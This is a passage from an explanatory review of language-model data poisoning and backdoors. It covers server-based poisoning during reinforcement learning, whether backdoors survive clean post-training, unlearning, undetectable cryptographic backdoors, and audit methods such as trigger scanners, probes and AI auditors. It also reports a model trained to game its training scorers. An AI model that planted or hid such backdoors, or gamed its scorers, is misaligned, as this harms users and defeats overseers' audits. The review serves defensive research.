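The server's replies could teach the model other things as well. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. Qwen copied the recommendation, and training reinforced it together with the answer. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server attached insecure code instead, the share of Qwen's answers with the same security flaw rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers for which Qwen had not contacted the server. Without poison in the fine-tuning data, the share stayed at 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 still sent questions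 to the server but refused to copy the advertisement, which Lai and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

This attack depends on conditions that a developer can prevent. The model must have internet access during training, and the server must stay online and give better answers than the model would alone. In the experiments, the server could look up the answer to every training question because the datasets were public. The initial habit must also be strong enough. When Lai and colleagues repeated the training on a model with less poison in its fine-tuning data, the backdoor did not grow. They expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it does not affect the score and to suppress it if it lowers the score.

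### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their results don't directly contradict each other.

| Study | Poisoned stage | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Largest model | Effect on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switching to German | More pretraining | 6.9 billion | Slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Switching to German | Fine-tuning on English answers to German questions | 6.9 billion | Almost gone |
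| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running a command | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 4 billion | Little decline after fine-tuning |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering harmful requests | DPO or PPO | 8 billion | Almost gone |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Pretraining | Favouring a company, with no trigger | Instruction tuning | 1.3 billion | Mostly gone in larger models |
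| Lai and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Consulting an attacker's server | Reinforcement learning | 8 billion (Haiku's size is not public) | Large increase |

The most promising explanation is that clean data removes a planted behaviour when it opposes that behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran DPO on examples from the same public collection of human safety comparisons between pairs of answers. This training almost eliminated the planted behaviour of answering harmful requests but hardly affected that of running a command. The collection contains many harmful requests with a preference for the safer answer, so it opposes the first behaviour even without the trigger. It contains little about shell commands. Souly and colleagues' English answers to German questions also opposed the planted behaviour in this way.

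An earlier experiment supports this explanation. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and others found in 2024 that a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning and DPO, while one that made it answer harmful requests mostly did not. Both backdoors were planted during pretraining, so the training stage can't explain the difference. If this explanation is right, post-training protects best against misbehaviour that developers already train against, and an attacker can choose a kind that they don't.

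The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on whether the planted behaviour raises the score. In Lai and colleagues' experiments it did, and the behaviour spread. Hu and colleagues trained on clean tasks where producing the attacker's command did not raise the score, and the rare-string backdoor tended to weaken. In one run with 50,000 poisoned documents and the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-attempt rate fell from 29.4% to 20.8%.

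But the two DPO results also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor in pretraining with about 100 million tokens of poison, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred short examples in fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues also set the learning rate for DPO five times higher, so each step could change the model more. The studies measured success differently too, and a backdoor that almost never works when each request is tried once may still work for some requests when each is tried 32 times. An experiment could settle much of this by planting the same backdoor at equal strength in two models, at a different stage of training in each, and then giving both identical post-training.

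The effect of model size is just as hard to interpret, because larger models kept more of Hu and colleagues' backdoor but less of the planted preference for a company. This may be because only the backdoor has a trigger. Training on clean answers about many subjects could move a general preference back towards normal without changing the response to a rare input. But this is a guess, since the two teams used different fine-tuning data and their model sizes barely overlap.

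All these models are small compared with current commercial ones. Hu and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly train models on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and that this training's effect on poison is unknown.

Results are equally mixed for agents that acquire a backdoor in fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested many such agents and found that further fine-tuning had effects ranging from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it intact.

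*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied ordinary backdoors that were not designed to last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well it survives clean post-training. Tests on ordinary backdoors may therefore overstate how well clean training protects against a determined attacker.

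### Unlearning the poison

A developer who discovers the poison after training can try to remove its effects directly. The goal of machine unlearning is to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced. The most reliable way is to delete those examples and retrain from scratch, but for a large language model that means paying for the whole training run twice. Most unlearning methods instead make a limited adjustment to the finished model.

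Even full retraining, like filtering before training, works only if the developer finds enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining on a dataset that still contains some of the poison brings the backdoor back. Their method works on the trained model and requires finding only part of it. The method lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

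Unlearning methods can fail even when they are given all the poisoned examples. *Position* (2026), a paper about what "unlearning" should mean for language models, describes tests of this by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025). Across several attacks and types of model, the methods often failed to remove the behaviour. A model can stop reproducing particular examples and still keep the general rule it learned from them.

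Knowing the trigger helps far more. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), researchers tried to unlearn five different backdoors. When they had recovered the trigger accurately, the attack success rate fell to about 5% or less in every case, and the models remained about as useful as before. When they used triggers guessed by a standard search method, the rate was still between 36% and 100%. The fruit sorter shows why. A shop that knows about the blue sticker can put one on some apples, photograph them and label them correctly. In those photographs s is 1, so training can now change v.

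Unlearning is also a stage of training, and an attacker can corrupt the data it uses. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) shows that poisoning some of the examples a developer wants a model to forget can leave the model with a hidden backdoor, even though the unlearning appears to have worked.

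## Can an audit of the finished model find a hidden backdoor?

Unlearning works well when the developer knows the trigger, but poisoned data doesn't come labelled with one. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still audit the finished model by examining its outputs or internals for unwanted behaviour.

A shop that distrusts its fruit sorter might want any of three things from an audit. It might just want to know whether somebody has tampered with the sorter, so it can buy another. It might want to find the trigger, so it can retrain the sorter to ignore it. Or it might want to make the backdoor useless without finding it, for instance by blurring every photograph until a sticker no longer shows. An audit can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

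### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

If a share p of inputs contains the trigger, the chance that n random tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p. If one clean photograph in a million shows a stickered apple, reaching that chance takes about three million tests.

Guessing the trigger works no better. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. An auditor who tried a billion strings a second would need about a million years to try them all. Even the right guess might not reveal the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the rare string produced the attacker's command in only one of 55 attempts.

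Microsoft's work on coding agents shows how normally a backdoored model can behave. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on records of coding sessions. Some of the records were poisoned and were meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when it came across a trigger, for example in a file. The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes the model and then publishes it, so the poison rate can be very high. In the most heavily poisoned versions, it was a quarter of all training examples.

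Those versions ran the command successfully in 84% to 95% of trials on unfamiliar code. Without the trigger, 11 of the 12 versions in the main tests never ran it, and the twelfth ran it in 5% of trials. Capability scores did not expose the backdoor either, and one poisoned model scored higher than its clean counterpart on a test of terminal tasks.

Syros and colleagues also made a backdoor that worked only if the software around the model offered the agent a particular tool. When the tool was available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in different software, even though the trigger was present. An auditor who knew the trigger but tested the model in the wrong software would therefore have missed the backdoor.

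The models that responded most reliably also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, so someone reading it could catch the attack as it happened. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which the reasoning of poisoned models looked innocent, and they did not test any audits. In the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

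### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests may not be enough to find every backdoor, because some may leave no trace that a test could detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it can sell this service to applicants.

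One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. If the unimportant digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it answers normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. Seeing a few doctored applications would not help, because each signature is valid for only one application.

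This method can put a backdoor in any model, but it hides the backdoor only from auditors who can't look inside. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can also be hidden from auditors who can look inside. Training these models normally starts from random numbers. The malicious trainer instead uses numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then follows the standard training method on the client's own data. An auditor who has the finished model, the training data and the starting numbers still has no efficient way to tell the model from a clean one.

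Clean data therefore doesn't guarantee a clean model. The adversary in these proofs controls the training, which gives them much more power than someone who posts poisoned comments on the web. The proofs don't show that poisoned data alone can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it probably couldn't, because known statistical tests detect traces of poison, but they didn't prove this. A year later, Khaddaj and colleagues argued that such tests rely on assumptions an attacker can violate.

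"Efficient" here means that the time a test takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The results depend on different assumptions about what no efficient method can do:

- The backdoor that works in any model requires secure digital signatures.
- The backdoor for the model type called random Fourier features relies on the hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
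- The backdoor for networks with a single hidden layer relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which was still an open question in late 2026. Researchers trust the assumptions because many attempts to break them have failed. They have studied lattice problems especially closely because new encryption standards depend on them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced an efficient method for solving lattice problems. Such a method would invalidate the proof for random Fourier features, but it would not automatically give auditors a practical test.

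The result also limits what an audit can certify about robustness. A model is robust if slight changes to an input don't change its answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust models. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, a malicious trainer can deliver a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a slight change to any input can flip its answer.

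### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

These proofs rule out efficient detection, but a client may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. The obvious method to try is further training, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. It was an open question whether their other two backdoors could also survive.

The bank could instead supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training method. That would block the backdoors hidden in the starting numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the proof is much less useful if the bank relies on the company to choose the method.

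Another option is to add noise to the input. Suppose the signature is in the last few digits of the loan amount. The bank can make many copies of each application, change the amount in each by a small random sum, and take the majority of the model's answers. The noise destroys the signature but barely changes the merits of the application. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can encode the signature in larger changes. The bank might then need so much noise that the model becomes useless for honest applications.

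*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes a more thorough method for some tasks. In a simple case, the correct credit score is a weighted sum of the numbers on the application. To score an application x, the bank picks random numbers r, has the model score x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second score from the first. Because the correct score is a weighted sum, the difference is the score for x if both answers are right. Each input looks random on its own, so it almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's signature. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and the bank can repeat the process with new random numbers to be more certain.

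This defence works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and the bank doesn't have to look inside the model. But it only works for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a rule with a suitable structure, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial. It is hard to see how to apply the defence to a chatbot, because nobody can add a random sentence to a request and then subtract its effect from the answer.

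Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a related question the same year in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their setting, an attacker changes a model's answer on one randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor. If an efficient learner could master the task, the defender can label random inputs with the suspect model and train a fresh model on them. The defender then compares the two models' answers to each new input. The random inputs almost never include the trigger, so the fresh model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the two models disagree when the trigger appears.

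The defence works only if the trigger is random, but a real attacker would choose it. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general. The backdoor can then be hidden so well that even a defender looking at the trigger can't recognise it.

Developers can also use practical methods that lack such proofs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. This method disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger, but the developer still needs some idea of which behaviour to provoke.

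### Questioning the model

Audits are easiest when the planted behaviour has no trigger, because ordinary questions can then reveal it. Draganov and colleagues audited the models they had poisoned to favour a person, country or religion. They used three methods:

- In direct questioning, they asked the model things like what its favourite thing was, and another language model judged whether "something is off" in the answers.
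- In pre-fill audits, they wrote the beginning of an answer about the model's loyalties and let it continue, and the same judge assessed the result.
- With Petri, an automated auditing tool, one language model interrogated the suspect over several turns and another assessed the conversation.

Direct questioning flagged a model with an ordinary planted preference in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%, so a developer could not treat one flag as proof. Pre-fill audits gave mixed results, and Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models. The direct questions were also well suited to finding a planted favourite because they asked about favourites. An auditor who didn't know what sort of behaviour to expect might ask about something else.

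Draganov and colleagues then audited models that showed a preference for one religion only when the request mentioned a particular politician. Direct questioning and pre-fill audits did much worse on these backdoored models, and Petri again barely distinguished them from the clean model. The probability calculation would predict this, because the questions didn't contain the trigger.

Human auditors have had some success when they could see more than the model's answers. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a planted objective. The model tried to please the automated scorers used in its training, including by exploiting their known flaws. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only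 question the model and did not find it. The objective affected ordinary answers and needed no trigger, so in that respect it was easier to find than a backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem in a public puzzle. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and invited people to find them. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying with a friend. They had full access to the models, including their internal activity, but they started by having an automated assistant ask all three a wide variety of questions, which did not work.

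### Reconstructing the trigger

A poisoned model may give away its trigger because it has memorised the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for language models around this weakness. It needs a copy of the model but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write whatever it finds likely. Repeat this with 510 different settings to get a varied set of texts.
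2. Find strings that recur in these texts, because a trigger would appear in many of the poisoned examples.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary requests and measure how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer. Inside the model, the processing of the request also tends to pay little attention to the trigger.
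4. Report the strings that produce this combination of signs most strongly.

The first step worked well in 12 models with the same planted backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the texts these models produced with the original training data, and the training examples that most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

An auditor may not need to find the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so an auditor could try every token in the vocabulary instead of every combination of five. Other models responded less to fragments, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words different from the planted trigger could produce harmful answers in backdoored models. But an attacker can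 make the trigger more precise, and training on clean data can do so by accident, as it did in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies more, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. These are good results for a method that starts with so little information. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

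The scanner works best on triggers that are fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. When the researchers ranked the texts by a score based on the model's internal activity, the relevant text came second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. This was only a partial test of the scanner, with one setting rather than 510, but it suggests that some backdoors leave little memorised text to find.

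These triggers are hard to find even when the planted behaviour is known. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it, such as the date being in a certain year. They looked for a change in the model's internal activity that would produce the action, then used known features of the model to interpret that change. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

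### Reading the model's internals

Detecting that a backdoor is active can be much easier than finding the trigger that activates it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Given a random case of misbehaviour and a random normal case, the probes rated the misbehaviour as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though the researchers built them from general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

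Such a probe could work as an alarm on a model in use. It is less helpful before release, because it has nothing to detect until an input contains the trigger. An attacker who knows about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

Finding the internal signs of a trigger also doesn't show how to remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Like Rathi and Radford, the researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered requests almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

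An auditor can also examine the model's weights without waiting for suspicious activity. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested this on a backdoor created without poisoned data, by changing a handful of neurons in a finished model. They gave two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, each in a separate session of up to two hours. The agents could inspect and run each model, but they had no original version for comparison and no hint about where an edit might be.

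| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 but never declared a model clean. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often, but it passed 47 edited models as clean, so a user can't fully rely on its clean verdicts.

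Zeng and colleagues also built a detector from five measurements of the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. Two of the measurements came from studying how the AI agents had found the edits, and the other three came from knowledge of how the attack works. With only the first two measurements, the detector caught as many edited models but wrongly flagged ten clean ones. Knowing the attack therefore prevented most of the false alarms, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar attack would lack that knowledge. The edited models were also all variants of the same three originals, so this test doesn't show whether the detector works on other kinds of edit.

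An audit may not work on poisoned models at all. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Poisoned data acts through ordinary training, so its effects are likely to be broad too. The most reliable check for direct edits is to compare the model with its original weights, but if the pretraining data was poisoned, there is no clean original to compare against.

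Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said in Pogorelec's article that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need and running their code in isolation. These measures limit the harm a backdoor can do, but they don't make the model trustworthy.

### Natural backdoors and false alarms

An audit can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary image and text classifiers from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. As with the tennis balls and antlers, these backdoors come from clean training data, and Tao and colleagues trace them mainly to the make-up of the dataset.

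Natural backdoors can be very effective. In one standard image model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In a model that classified film reviews, adding one ordinary word reversed the label on 90% of the test reviews.

Many scanners look for a change that pushes a model towards one answer whatever the input, and report a backdoor if the change is small enough. But clean models can have natural triggers that are smaller than planted ones. In a comparison by Tao and colleagues, the planted patch covered 4.6% of the image, five times as much as the natural one. A scanner with a size limit between the two would report the clean model and miss the poisoned one, while a scanner with a limit high enough to catch the planted patch would report both.

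The scanners that Tao and colleagues tested, which were designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. Scanners that miss most natural backdoors will raise fewer false alarms about poisoning, but they also leave users exposed to faults that an attacker can exploit in the same way. Retraining removed the natural backdoors and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Whether anyone planted the fault matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the supplier, but it may not matter to someone who only wants a reliable model.

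A scanner like that of Bullwinkel and colleagues should be less prone to this problem, because it begins with text the model has memorised. The model may not have memorised a natural trigger, since such a trigger need not appear repeatedly in any training text. So far, though, the evidence for this comes from only 13 clean models.

As with filtering documents, false alarms matter more when poison is rare. Suppose a public website hosts 10,000 models and 10 of them contain an edit like the one Zeng and colleagues studied. At its measured rates, their detector would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 970 clean models, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. GPT-6 Astra would catch about seven and flag about 100 clean models, but its false-alarm rate is based on one mistake in 103 models, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Someone would then have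 to examine every flagged model more closely, and that search might find natural backdoors in the clean ones.
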